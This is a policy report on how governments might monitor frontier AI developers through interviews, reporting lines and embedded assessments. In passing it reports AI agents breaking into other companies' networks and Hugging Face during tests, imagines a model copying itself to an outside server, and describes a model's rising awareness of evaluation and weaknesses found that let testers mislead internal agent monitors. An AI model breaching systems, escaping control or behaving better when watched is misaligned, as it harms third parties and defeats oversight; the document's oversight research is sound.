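# Government units that monitor frontier AI developers: interviews, contingency plans, risk estimates and staffing

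## What a monitoring unit is and why governments might need one

A government AI monitoring unit is a public body, or part of one, that tracks what frontier AI companies are doing and planning and keeps ministers and agencies informed. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, including ones that no customer has used yet. The companies that train these systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called "developers" or "labs". Several governments already do part of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) study models by agreement with the companies, and the European Union, California and New York require developers to report on some of their risks.

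A monitoring unit is best defined by its output: knowledge about developers, warnings when something changes, and advice on how to respond. A regulator, by contrast, makes and enforces rules. A testing laboratory measures models that others give it. An intelligence service covertly collects information its target wants to keep secret, and an outside auditor checks a company against a standard, often at the company's expense.

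The word "monitor" does not reliably identify a monitoring unit. The MONITOR Act, a new bill in the US Senate, would regulate developers through a full licensing regime in which they need approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six US companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety", but those auditors will work for the companies. One organisation can do two of these jobs. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's unpublished framework for frontier models as a de facto licensing system. The officials who run it presumably learn a good deal about unreleased models, although their job is still to grant or refuse permission.

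A harder case is a public body that receives every new model shortly before release, tests whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons, and reports the results, but never asks the company what it will build next. This body produces knowledge and may well give a useful warning, but it is not a monitoring unit because it cannot tell a minister anything about a model until the developer has decided to release it. By then the developer has already chosen how far to train the model and whether to use it internally. A monitoring unit would still want the results from such a testing laboratory.

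In June 2023, the same week that three leading labs promised the British government early access to their models, Mulani and Whittlestone called for written reports on each large training run as well, ideally starting at least a month before training began. They argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that access to the finished model could not replace these reports, because the reports would probably include results from tests that officials lacked the skill to run, would cover things that nobody can learn by using a model, such as the computing power used to train it, and would provide some of the information before training had finished. Testing and monitoring do overlap in places. For example, a laboratory that tests partly trained models and plots the results across generations has started to forecast, which is monitoring work.

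### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further in particular skills and in behaving as intended, testing it along the way. The developer then uses the model internally to write code, run experiments or generate training data for other models. Finally, it may release the model to customers. According to Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, OpenAI finished the main stage of training for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. The gap has since narrowed, which Buck attributes to competition. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement, according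 to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Buck puts the delay before Anthropic published test results at one month.

A government that sees only released systems therefore learns about new capabilities late, and the version used inside the company can also differ from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a system read private code or launch training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released product from user reports, press coverage and independent research, but they know only what the company chooses to tell them about internal use. During that internal use, the model may be helping to build its successor. Anthropic reports that staff using Mythos Preview became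 four times as productive on average, a figure cited by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. Self-reported productivity is an imprecise measure, but even a much smaller gain would mean that officials who first see a model at its release are behind the developer's current work.

### Two meanings of "internal risk assessment"

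The term "internal risk assessment" regularly causes confusion because it refers to two different documents. One is a company's assessment of its own systems, particularly those it uses in-house. In a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a developer write such a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that the report argue why the model is safe to deploy. The other is an estimate that government officials make for the government's own use. According to CNA, the White House referred to one in December 2026 when it repeated "the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat.

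Officials can use a company's report as evidence for the government's estimate, but not as a replacement for it. The company has an interest in concluding that its model is safe to use, and officials may have reason to weigh the same facts differently. Calling the company's document a risk report and the government's an estimate helps to distinguish them.

### Early proposals

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) first set out the idea in detail. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so continually, so that changes show up. Their concerns were typical of the time: facial recognition, deepfakes, biased image classifiers and recommendation systems that radicalise people. Governments would rely mostly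 on public sources, counting research papers, following scores on standard tests, estimating the computing power behind large models and testing products already on the market. A footnote ruled out privileged access to companies, so officials would see only what an ordinary customer could.

They also predicted what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would deploy harmful products that officials had no tools to address. The information gap between government and industry would widen until an unpleasant surprise led to hurried lawmaking. Private funders would pay for measurement schemes that suited commercial interests. At least the prediction about the information gap soon came true. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. That June, Mulani and Whittlestone called the policy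 response to ChatGPT hasty and panicked, though Whittlestone was judging her own forecast.

*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, started from the 2021 definitions and examined what only a government could add. It surveyed the private trackers then in operation. One was run by Epoch, a research group with a database of more than 500 notable models, which relied on developers publishing details and so would miss unreleased models. The report argued that a government could obtain commercially sensitive information as a trusted intermediary, or by law if trust failed. It proposed that Britain ask frontier labs to tell it when they began large training runs, and suggested a central body with direct monitoring relationships with the developers. It left open which legal powers the work would need.

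Over two years, the proposal changed from monitoring the public record to questioning companies about their private plans, and Whittlestone's own position changed too. During that time, the public record became less informative.

### The argument for monitoring

Drawn together from these proposals and later ones, the general case has five premises:

1. Governments must make decisions that depend on facts about unreleased systems.
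2. Those facts sit inside companies.
3. Companies will not volunteer all of them.
4. A public body could obtain the facts and interpret them.
5. Government could then act.

Each premise has drawn a serious objection, or invites one.

Governments may need information about unreleased AI systems because some harms can occur before release and some government responses take a long time. Most harm comes from use, and Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that tests before release cannot fully predict what a system will do in the world. They recommend that governments collect data on usage and incidents. This seems right for their main examples, such as biased screening of job applicants or the displacement of workers, where officials lose little by waiting for the product. But *AI models can be dangerous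 before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists three dangers that don't depend on release: thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR described these as possibilities, not as incidents that had happened. Cryptography is an example of a slow response. Hashim and colleagues reported that after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. Replacing the encryption a country relies on takes time, so it helps officials to learn of a new way to break it as early as possible.

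Buck has challenged the claim that the important facts sit inside companies. He asked how many months early he would have to learn what he would eventually learn as an outsider for that to be worth as much to him as a job at a frontier company. His median guess was 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked gave similar answers. If that is right, a monitoring unit would take a lot of work and give a government only a modest head start.

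The figure may understate how far behind outsiders are. Buck constantly talks to staff at these companies and hears rumours that a civil servant in an economics ministry would not. He was also judging the information's value to a safety researcher, who has less use for a company's release schedule than a minister does. And he expects insiders' advantage to grow if one company gets far enough ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models to keep its lead. By then, two months might cover far more progress than they do now. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) goes further, suggesting that companies may only ever use future systems internally. Open sources can fill part of the gap. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes that a wide range of participants watch large computing clusters, training loads and unusual movements in financial markets for signs that an AI system has escaped control.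 But it also identifies access to closed company data as the main constraint.

AI companies already disclose a fair amount voluntarily, but they have reasons to hold back. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions for a report on sabotage risk, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers attack non-public versions of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues, who report these cases and favour more disclosure, explain why a company might still keep information to itself. Figures on how it divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy. News of a large shift towards internal use could provoke competitors into speeding up. An admission that models work for long stretches with little human review could prompt regulators to step in, and they concede that this last worry may remain even if the disclosure is confidential.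 Relying on voluntary disclosure also skews a government's picture of the industry since, as Stein and colleagues mention, the companies that share most may not be the ones it most needs to hear from. Some therefore still want disclosure to be mandatory. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models.

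Private evaluators such as METR could do this monitoring instead of the state. They have the expertise and can often hire and publish more freely than a ministry, but they have no right of access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quoted a source saying that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". This dependence also leads to short testing windows and limited access. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a survey in which almost all algorithm auditors said their largest barriers were companies' reluctance to take part and auditors' weak means of enforcement. Many also wanted to publish findings that confidentiality agreements kept secret. A public body could overcome these barriers if it had legal powers. Without them, it would be in much the same position as METR and would need other advantages to justify itself, such as access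 to classified information or direct contact with ministers.

Interpretation is the weaker half of this premise. *The Closing Window* (2026) strongly favours government tracking of AI capabilities, but acknowledges that standard tests often miss important abilities and that nobody can readily turn a test score into a level of risk. Founding an office doesn't make a government competent either. CAISI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Kwon and Casper describe a further problem, which is that officials need information to know what to demand, but can get that information only by demanding it. Stein and colleagues offer the most sensible way out, which is to start with a few data points, see how useful they are, and ask better questions next time. Mulani and Whittlestone thought that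 a policy manager and two experts could begin the work. They also warned that a lab required to hand over every worrying test result has a reason to run fewer tests. They suggested promising labs limits on how government would use the results, possibly including protection from liability, though such limits would make the results less useful to the government.

Warnings from a monitoring unit would be useful even if the government couldn't stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. The three leading bills before the US Congress, including MONITOR, would each let a new regulator block dangerous models, which suggests that officials don't securely hold that power now. But governments can already tell hospitals and banks to patch their software, change encryption standards, draw up emergency plans or introduce a bill, and each of these goes better with a few months' notice.

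*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that states should put more weight on building their capacity to respond to crises and less on comparing risks accurately. Experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive, so the paper considers accurate comparisons intractable, whereas the capacity to respond is useful across many possible futures. This is a good argument about where to spend money, and a government that had to choose between a monitoring unit and a working emergency service should probably choose the emergency service. But somebody still has to notice that the emergency has begun. Developers have promised to take certain precautions if their models cross stated thresholds, and the paper notes that there is no reliable way to confirm whether one has been crossed.

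The complaint does apply to a unit that nobody listens to. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark described the natural way for their own proposal to fail as a government paying for a measurement body whose work never quite reaches the people making decisions. They advised starting with small projects that a particular official had asked for.

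## Interviewing developers about their capabilities and plans

A monitoring unit can begin its work without new legal powers by asking the people who build frontier systems what they know and expect. These interviews are usually semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer covers a fixed list of topics but follows up on the answers. They add to test results, which show what a model could do on the day of the test, and to documents, which show what a company chose to write down. Staff can also describe what they expect from models that don't exist yet, where they disagree with colleagues, how the company intends to use its next system, and whether they believe its safety plan will work.

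Companies have to forecast their own progress to decide what to train next. According to US Department of Defense contracts quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, frontier labs have "a clear vision of the next wave of frontier AI technological developments" and can help the department avoid strategic surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the outlet this claim was dubious. She cited recent cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and she questioned whether such firms were fit to help build guardrails at all. She may be right, but officials need to know even a poor forecast, because the company will base its spending and hiring on it.

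Disagreement within a field or company rarely reaches the public record. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports on 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than its author had expected and concluded that outsiders would underestimate how split the field is. Companies have even more reason than a research field to present one position. Leicht complains in *Send Them In* that when an AI company replies to a letter from US lawmakers, its employees soon disavow the reply.

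Interviewers need to find out whether a developer's staff believe its safety plan, and nuclear regulators have long faced a similar problem. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on assessing a plant's safety culture recommends asking staff about its norms, the mostly unwritten rules for "how we do things around here", which may not match the stated policy. For example, an AI company's policy might say that a committee must approve each new internal use of a model, and the staff will know whether the committee has ever refused one.

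A written questionnaire would be cheaper than interviews, and American local governments have tried one. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form with 23 open questions that public agencies send to companies selling them AI products, drawing on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people who wrote or used them. Agencies wanted the forms for assessing risk, but vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk chore, so the answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer needed. The forms worked better for starting a conversation. The vendors interviewed were small firms, and a frontier developer answering a government in confidence might write more candidly. However, it would still decide alone how much detail to give, and nobody would be there to ask what a vague answer meant.

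### The 2024 proposal

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a US agency regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, for example every month. It suggested the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, for this role. Officials would ask about the most impressive capabilities, the capabilities most worrying for national security, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and its safety plans and safety culture. Wasil and four co-authors wrote a separate paper on the method the same year, *Understanding Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks Through Semi-Structured Interviews*.

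Their main reason for interviewing developers is that researchers are often the first to notice a new capability or an early sign of danger. The executive order in force at the time required developers to tell the government about plans to train large models and to share the results of safety tests. But if a researcher noticed a worrying ability halfway through development, without a formal test, the company had no duty to report it. Reporting rules have changed since then, but any rule that depends on formal tests will leave a similar gap.

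The monthly interval matters because a unit that interviewed Anthropic's staff every month would have had at least one chance to hear about Mythos Preview in the six weeks before its announcement, while one that interviewed them quarterly might have had none. The drawback is that researchers would answer much the same questions twelve times a year. A reasonable compromise would be a short monthly conversation with a few people and a full round of interviews two or three times a year.

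Wasil and colleagues cite interview guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration and the NRC as precedents, including the NRC's *Gathering Inspection Information Through Interviews* (2010). The techniques should transfer well, but an AI monitoring unit without legal powers won't have a nuclear inspector's leverage. The inspector interviews the staff of a company that needs a government licence to operate, while the monitoring unit needs the company's agreement to interview anyone.

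### Running an interview programme

The unit first has to choose whom to interview. Executives know the budget, the release plans and who makes the final decision. Researchers know how the model behaves when it works and when it fails, and safety staff know which of their objections were overruled. It helps to ask all of them the same question, because an executive may describe a rule that no engineer has heard of. The unit should pick names from a staff list instead of accepting the company's nominees, and it should include people who have recently left. It can also ask each interviewee to suggest others. Graduate School USA's *Characteristics of Effective Interviews*, a lesson for auditors, covers such referrals. One team of researchers improved on the idea by asking participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

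Individual interviews suit this work better than group sessions. In a group, a few people can dominate, others feel pressure to agree, and anyone worried about confidentiality is likely to keep quiet. Six interviews at each of five companies would make 30 per round, which is a lot for a small unit but probably enough to reveal a disagreement.

Before the interviews, officials should read what the company has already written, including its safety framework and latest risk report, so that they can use the time to ask about what those documents leave out. The NRC expects its inspectors to do similar reading before they discuss a plant's safety culture with staff.

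The unit should ask everyone some of the same questions, in the same words, in every round so that it can compare the answers. Key terms need fixed definitions too, because two people who disagree about whether "automated research" has arrived may just mean different things by it. The rest of the interview can be open. *Communication Skills for Regulators*, a job aid for food inspectors, recommends questions that begin with "what", "how", "when" or "why", and reserves direct ones for confirming a fact or ending a discussion. In one example, an inspector asks a cook to explain a process that the inspector has just watched. Similarly, an official can ask a developer to explain a test result that the official has already seen.

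NRC training slides on interviewing advise inspectors to paraphrase an answer back to the interviewee to check that they have understood it. The slides also warn that plant staff will discuss the inspector's questions and behaviour among themselves, which may affect how later interviewees approach their own interviews. An official who looks alarmed at one answer may therefore get more guarded answers from people interviewed afterwards.

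A short protocol on a developer's plans might look like this:

| Question | What to check the answer against |
|---|---|
| What can your best internal model do that no released model can? | Test results, or a demonstration |
| What will your models be able to do in six months that they can't do now? How likely is that? | What has happened six months later |
| How much of your own work did models do last month? | Usage logs, and colleagues' answers |
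| What will the company use the next model for before any customer has it? | The company's risk report on internal use |
| What result would make you stop, and who decides? | The published safety framework, and the answers of people at other levels |
| When did a safety concern last delay something, and for how long? | Project schedules and meeting records |
| Which part of the safety plan would you least like to depend on? | The evidence the company gives for that part |
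| Who here disagrees with you, and what would they tell me? | An interview with that person |

The question about stopping is the most important one. A good answer specifies a result, a person and an action. If the answer is only "We would take it very seriously", the official should ask what happened the last time a result was worrying, because what people did then is better evidence than what they think they would do. If answers differ between levels of the company, it may have a rule on paper that nobody is ready to apply.

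Before an interview begins, officials should tell the interviewee who will see the notes and whether that includes the employer. The government can promise not to attribute remarks to individuals or show the notes to the company, but it can't promise complete secrecy, because officials have to report any immediate danger they hear about. Even when the notes leave out names, an employer may recognise a speaker from a single technical detail if, for example, only four people work on a particular safeguard. The unit may therefore have to leave that detail out of its reports or wait until it gets the same fact from another source. It must also avoid revealing one developer's secrets to another, which is a real risk when the same officials visit all the leading companies within a few weeks.

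Officials need other kinds of evidence to check what staff say. When NRC inspectors assess whether workers at a plant feel free to raise concerns, they review records of past problems, read the plant's policies and training materials, interview staff, and watch how supervisors and employees deal with each other. A unit that only conducts interviews can't observe those interactions without access to the company's premises. It can still separate facts from perspectives, which is another part of the auditors' lesson from Graduate School USA. For example, officials could use logs to confirm a factual claim such as "The model wrote most of our code last month." When staff offer a perspective, such as "We would notice if the model were deceiving us," it is useful to record how many people share it and why.

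Finally, the unit has to record how answers change. If four of five safety researchers at a company thought in March that its safeguards would hold for the next model, but only two think so in June, that is a warning even if no test score has changed. The unit should then ask the two who changed their minds why. The comparison works only if the unit interviews some of the same people each time, because otherwise the change may come from who was interviewed.

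### What interview exercises have found

Several public bodies and researchers have run one-off exercises of this kind. The largest was by Gladstone AI, a firm with four staff, which the US State Department commissioned in November 2022 to write a report on AI risk. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the interviewees included members of the executive, policy, safety and capabilities teams at top labs, as well as academics, AI auditors, civil society groups and sceptics about AI risk. Gladstone also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for flaws in its analysis.

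Harris said that interviews with frontier researchers showed labs were under heavy pressure to speed up and were increasingly hiring people more interested in capabilities than in risks. Many executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach, which he saw as an opportunity for the government to introduce safeguards. A test or a published policy would be unlikely to reveal either finding. But Harris said that his firm knew many of the field's main contributors personally and had expected a radical acceleration in AI since 2020. Interviewers who already hold a view and choose people they know may hear a lot of agreement. The 200 interviews were spread across many kinds of organisation, so the total is weak evidence of how widely staff at any one lab held these opinions.

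AISI has used interviews for a narrower purpose, funding Epoch AI to ask researchers for their predictions about the automation of AI research and how to test for it (AISI, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*). *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports that participants considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected progress to come first in coding. Most predicted that AI systems able to solve the existing engineering tests would speed up research significantly. They also wanted harder, more open-ended tests and closer measurement of reliability. Eight participants are too few to support a forecast, but they can tell a testing team which of its tests matter. In October 2025, AISI published takeaways from another set of expert interviews, on what stands in the way of AI that could automate most cognitive work (*Mapping the limitations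 of current AI systems*).

The most fully documented interviews are those in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 about AI systems that help to build better AI systems. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four had done so before; most of the others were academics. The team found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how automation might unfold, how companies and other organisations would behave, and the risks and remedies. Participants were anonymous by default, could skip questions, and could review their quotations before publication.

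Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it would happen, and academics were more doubtful of an explosive acceleration than company researchers were. Almost all favoured transparency measures, but they were split over "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a major response from companies or governments if crossed.

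The most useful answers for a monitoring unit concern secrecy. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. As reasons for secrecy, 12 participants mentioned wanting to keep such models from competitors, and 10 mentioned the shortage of computing power, which a company could use for its own research instead of serving customers. Ten mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason for release. Seven expected the government to intervene against secrecy, including one company researcher who predicted that the FBI would raid the lab. Officials would presumably want to know that people in the industry expect them to intervene, especially if they have no plans to do so.

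The study's summary states that 17 of 25 participants expected advanced coding and research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments, which suggests a much firmer consensus than half of 20. The two figures may reflect different wording or different treatment of mixed answers. A unit that compares rounds of interviews has to settle such choices in advance, or a change in sorting will look like a change in opinion. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to sort some of the answers into categories. A government that did this would be using a developer's product to interpret interviews about that developer and its rivals, so it should at least run the model on its own computers and have a person check a sample.

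None of these exercises was strictly monitoring, because each collected opinions over a single period, and the published ones combined results across companies instead of tracking each company's plans. They do show that some staff at frontier companies will talk to outsiders about sensitive subjects. But only 14% of the people Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview, and those who refused may have had different views or more to hide.

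### Coached, mistaken and frightened interviewees

A company that knows the questions in advance can prepare its staff. ScottMadden's *PSEG Case Study Responding to Regulatory Findings* (2013) describes how the consultancy helped a US nuclear station prepare for an NRC inspection, using "key messages" and targeted communications. The station risked a more intensive inspection, which would have cost an estimated $100–200 million to prepare for. The NRC made no further findings and praised the energy of staff in focus groups. Briefing staff isn't the same as scripting their answers, and the preparation may have improved the station's safety culture, but an inspector would struggle to confirm that from interviews alone.

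Fixed questions make it easier for a company to coach its staff, who will know the questions after the first round. The unit can keep these questions for comparison and use follow-ups about particular events to learn more. Teaching thirty people consistent details of a delay that never happened is much harder than teaching them what the policy says about stopping a training run, and any of them may later leave the company and describe the coaching. If several people use the same unusual phrase, that suggests preparation, though the phrase could also come from a staff meeting.

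Interviewees who are sincere but wrong are a harder problem, because they pass all of these checks. They give details, their colleagues agree with them, and they willingly show documents. Researchers disagree about when AI will automate their work, so many of them must be mistaken, however honest and well informed they are. Company staff know more than academics about unreleased models, but they also work with people who expect rapid progress and may own shares whose value depends on it. More interviews at the same company won't correct an error that everyone there shares.

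The unit should treat developers' confidence in a safety plan mainly as evidence of how the company will behave. A team that is sure its safeguards work will probably use the model more freely and check it less often. To find out whether the safeguards do work, the unit should rely on tests and outside experts. Officials learn more from doubt than from confidence, because an employee who criticises the plan is going against the employer's interest and, usually, the view of colleagues.

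Employees may know what is wrong but be too frightened to say it. In 2024, former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a statement called *Right to Warn*, which Wasil and colleagues quote at length. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside the company, and that some of them feared retaliation. More recent evidence is mixed. A copy of the signature list of a public statement by frontier company employees, saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 entries on 28 July 2026, of which 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The other signatories evidently thought that signing openly was safe enough, but putting one's name to a public letter is less risky than telling an official that a particular safeguard doesn't work.

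Routine interviews give such employees some protection. If the unit interviews thirty people every few months, being one of them doesn't attract suspicion. This works only if the company doesn't choose the interviewees or send a lawyer, and if it agrees in writing that its confidentiality agreements don't apply to these conversations. Refusing these terms suggests that the company's staff can't speak freely.

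### Reporting lines for employees

Alternatively, governments can let employees raise concerns with officials through a protected reporting line, backed by rules against retaliation. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, calls for employees of frontier companies to have this kind of protected channel for reporting risks to public safety or national security to the appropriate government offices. Wasil and colleagues recommend that at least one government hotline have staff trained to recognise AI emergencies. They suggest adding these staff to an existing hotline, such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or setting up a new one.

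Employees can use a reporting line between interview rounds, even if the unit never selected them for an interview. If someone discovers that a model has copied itself to an outside server, a monthly interview is far too slow. But employees will only call if they recognise the problem, know the line exists and accept the risk. In one of the emergency scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, worried employees have no idea whom to contact. When nobody calls, officials can't tell whether all is well or employees are afraid to use the line. Interviews reach people who would never have called, including satisfied ones, so the unit learns what is normal and how common a complaint is.

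Whistleblower protection is also harder to design for AI than for fraud or pollution. *Right to Warn* pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that concerned its signatories were not yet regulated. An employee who reports that the company is training a model too fast may be describing something lawful. California has since passed a law protecting some frontier company staff who report catastrophic risks, but an employee elsewhere may still have to work out whether the law covers a concern before raising it. An interview avoids part of this difficulty because the official asks the question and the employee can answer without accusing anyone.

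A government that can afford both interviews and a hotline for developers' employees should have the same people run them. Someone answering a general crime hotline may not see why faster AI research is a security matter, and may not know whom to tell. An official who has interviewed the caller's colleagues for a year can judge whether the report is new, ask the right follow-up questions, and raise the subject in the next round of interviews without revealing that anyone called.

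## Seeing for oneself inside the company

To learn whether a safeguard works, as well as whether the staff trust it, someone has to go into the company and try it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this an embedded assessment in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Independent evaluators get roughly an employee's access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They might attend the meeting that decides whether to use a new model internally, read the records of past incidents, or try to get a harmful action past the software that monitors the company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

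Most outside testing so far has been remote. The developer gives testers a connection to a model, and they send it tasks and study the results. They can learn a lot about the model this way, but very little about what it has permission to do inside the company or who reads the alerts when it misbehaves. A developer could build a copy of its internal set-up for remote testers, but the real one changes constantly and the testers would struggle to confirm that the copy matched.

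A periodic audit covers more than a remote test, but the company may change its systems soon after the auditor leaves. A resident inspector stays permanently, as some embedded evaluators do, but works for the government and has a legal right to be there.

### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office on the site. Once they have passed the usual security and radiation checks, they must also get the same immediate access as regular employees. Employees must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Residents spend much of their time in the control room, at the plant's daily meetings and looking at equipment, so they can compare what managers report with what they have seen themselves. The NRC grades findings by their importance for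 safety. The operator has to correct the problem, and a serious finding leads to more inspections, which the nuclear station that hired ScottMadden was trying to avoid. The NRC also rotates its residents so that they don't grow too close to one plant.

Large banks have a similar arrangement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. By law, they may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and they report to the Comptroller. They usually raise weaknesses with the bank's management and board in confidence, and the OCC can issue a public enforcement order if the bank doesn't fix them. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

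Charnock and colleagues cite both arrangements as precedents for AI. However, national banks need a charter and nuclear operators need a licence, so neither can turn inspectors away, while evaluators have had to negotiate access to AI companies. Permanent presence also has limits, since examiners were already working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

### The first engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI

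In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that he had substantial access and that staff answered his questions throughout. He found several weaknesses the company had not known about, including gaps in what the monitors covered and ways to mislead them. Anthropic fixed one of these weaknesses within a day. METR concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report.

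Charnock and colleagues emphasise that some of these weaknesses were "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Rein also wrote that many were easy to guess, but an outsider would still have needed access to the live system to confirm a guess. The exercise is therefore good evidence that going inside the company reveals things that remote testing can't.

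It was also very small, with one person examining part of one company's safeguards once. METR's public account describes no procedure in case Anthropic refused to fix a problem. Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report, but only some of his colleagues at METR received even a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May but mentions no government recipient.

The second engagement came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had planned to spend two days there. In their first draft they raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, and in the second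 they noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each draft and supplied more data, so they spent six days there in total.

Even then, three people couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, they also couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. They could therefore describe in detail how the agents under investigation behaved, but they couldn't tell the public whether OpenAI had responded adequately, which would matter at least as much to a government.

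OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that, apart from redactions they flag, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they say they stand by their substantive claims, but that knowing the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. A resident inspector has less reason to worry about losing future access, because the plant can't refuse it.

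METR announced in October that, in a third exercise, one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had again found new weaknesses.

### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for a developer and its evaluators to settle before an assessment begins. They focus on the risks from internal use.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
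|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How should they gather information? | Working with systems; talking to staff; reading documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; continuously | Continuously |
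| When should they look? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all four in advance, and give reasons for refusing any request |
| What should they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the assessment happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly, with evaluators controlling the text |
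| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; government | A named senior employee, then the board, with government added later |

Model alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, is the hardest of the three areas to examine. Access to the company's training process is particularly useful here because bad behaviour can appear partway through training and then stop being visible, so someone who tests only the finished model may miss it. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, for example, the rate at which the model expressed awareness that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues also suggest asking technical staff whether current alignment methods will still work in three, six and twelve months, and whether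 replacements will be ready. A monitoring unit should prioritise those answers over the rest of the assessment.

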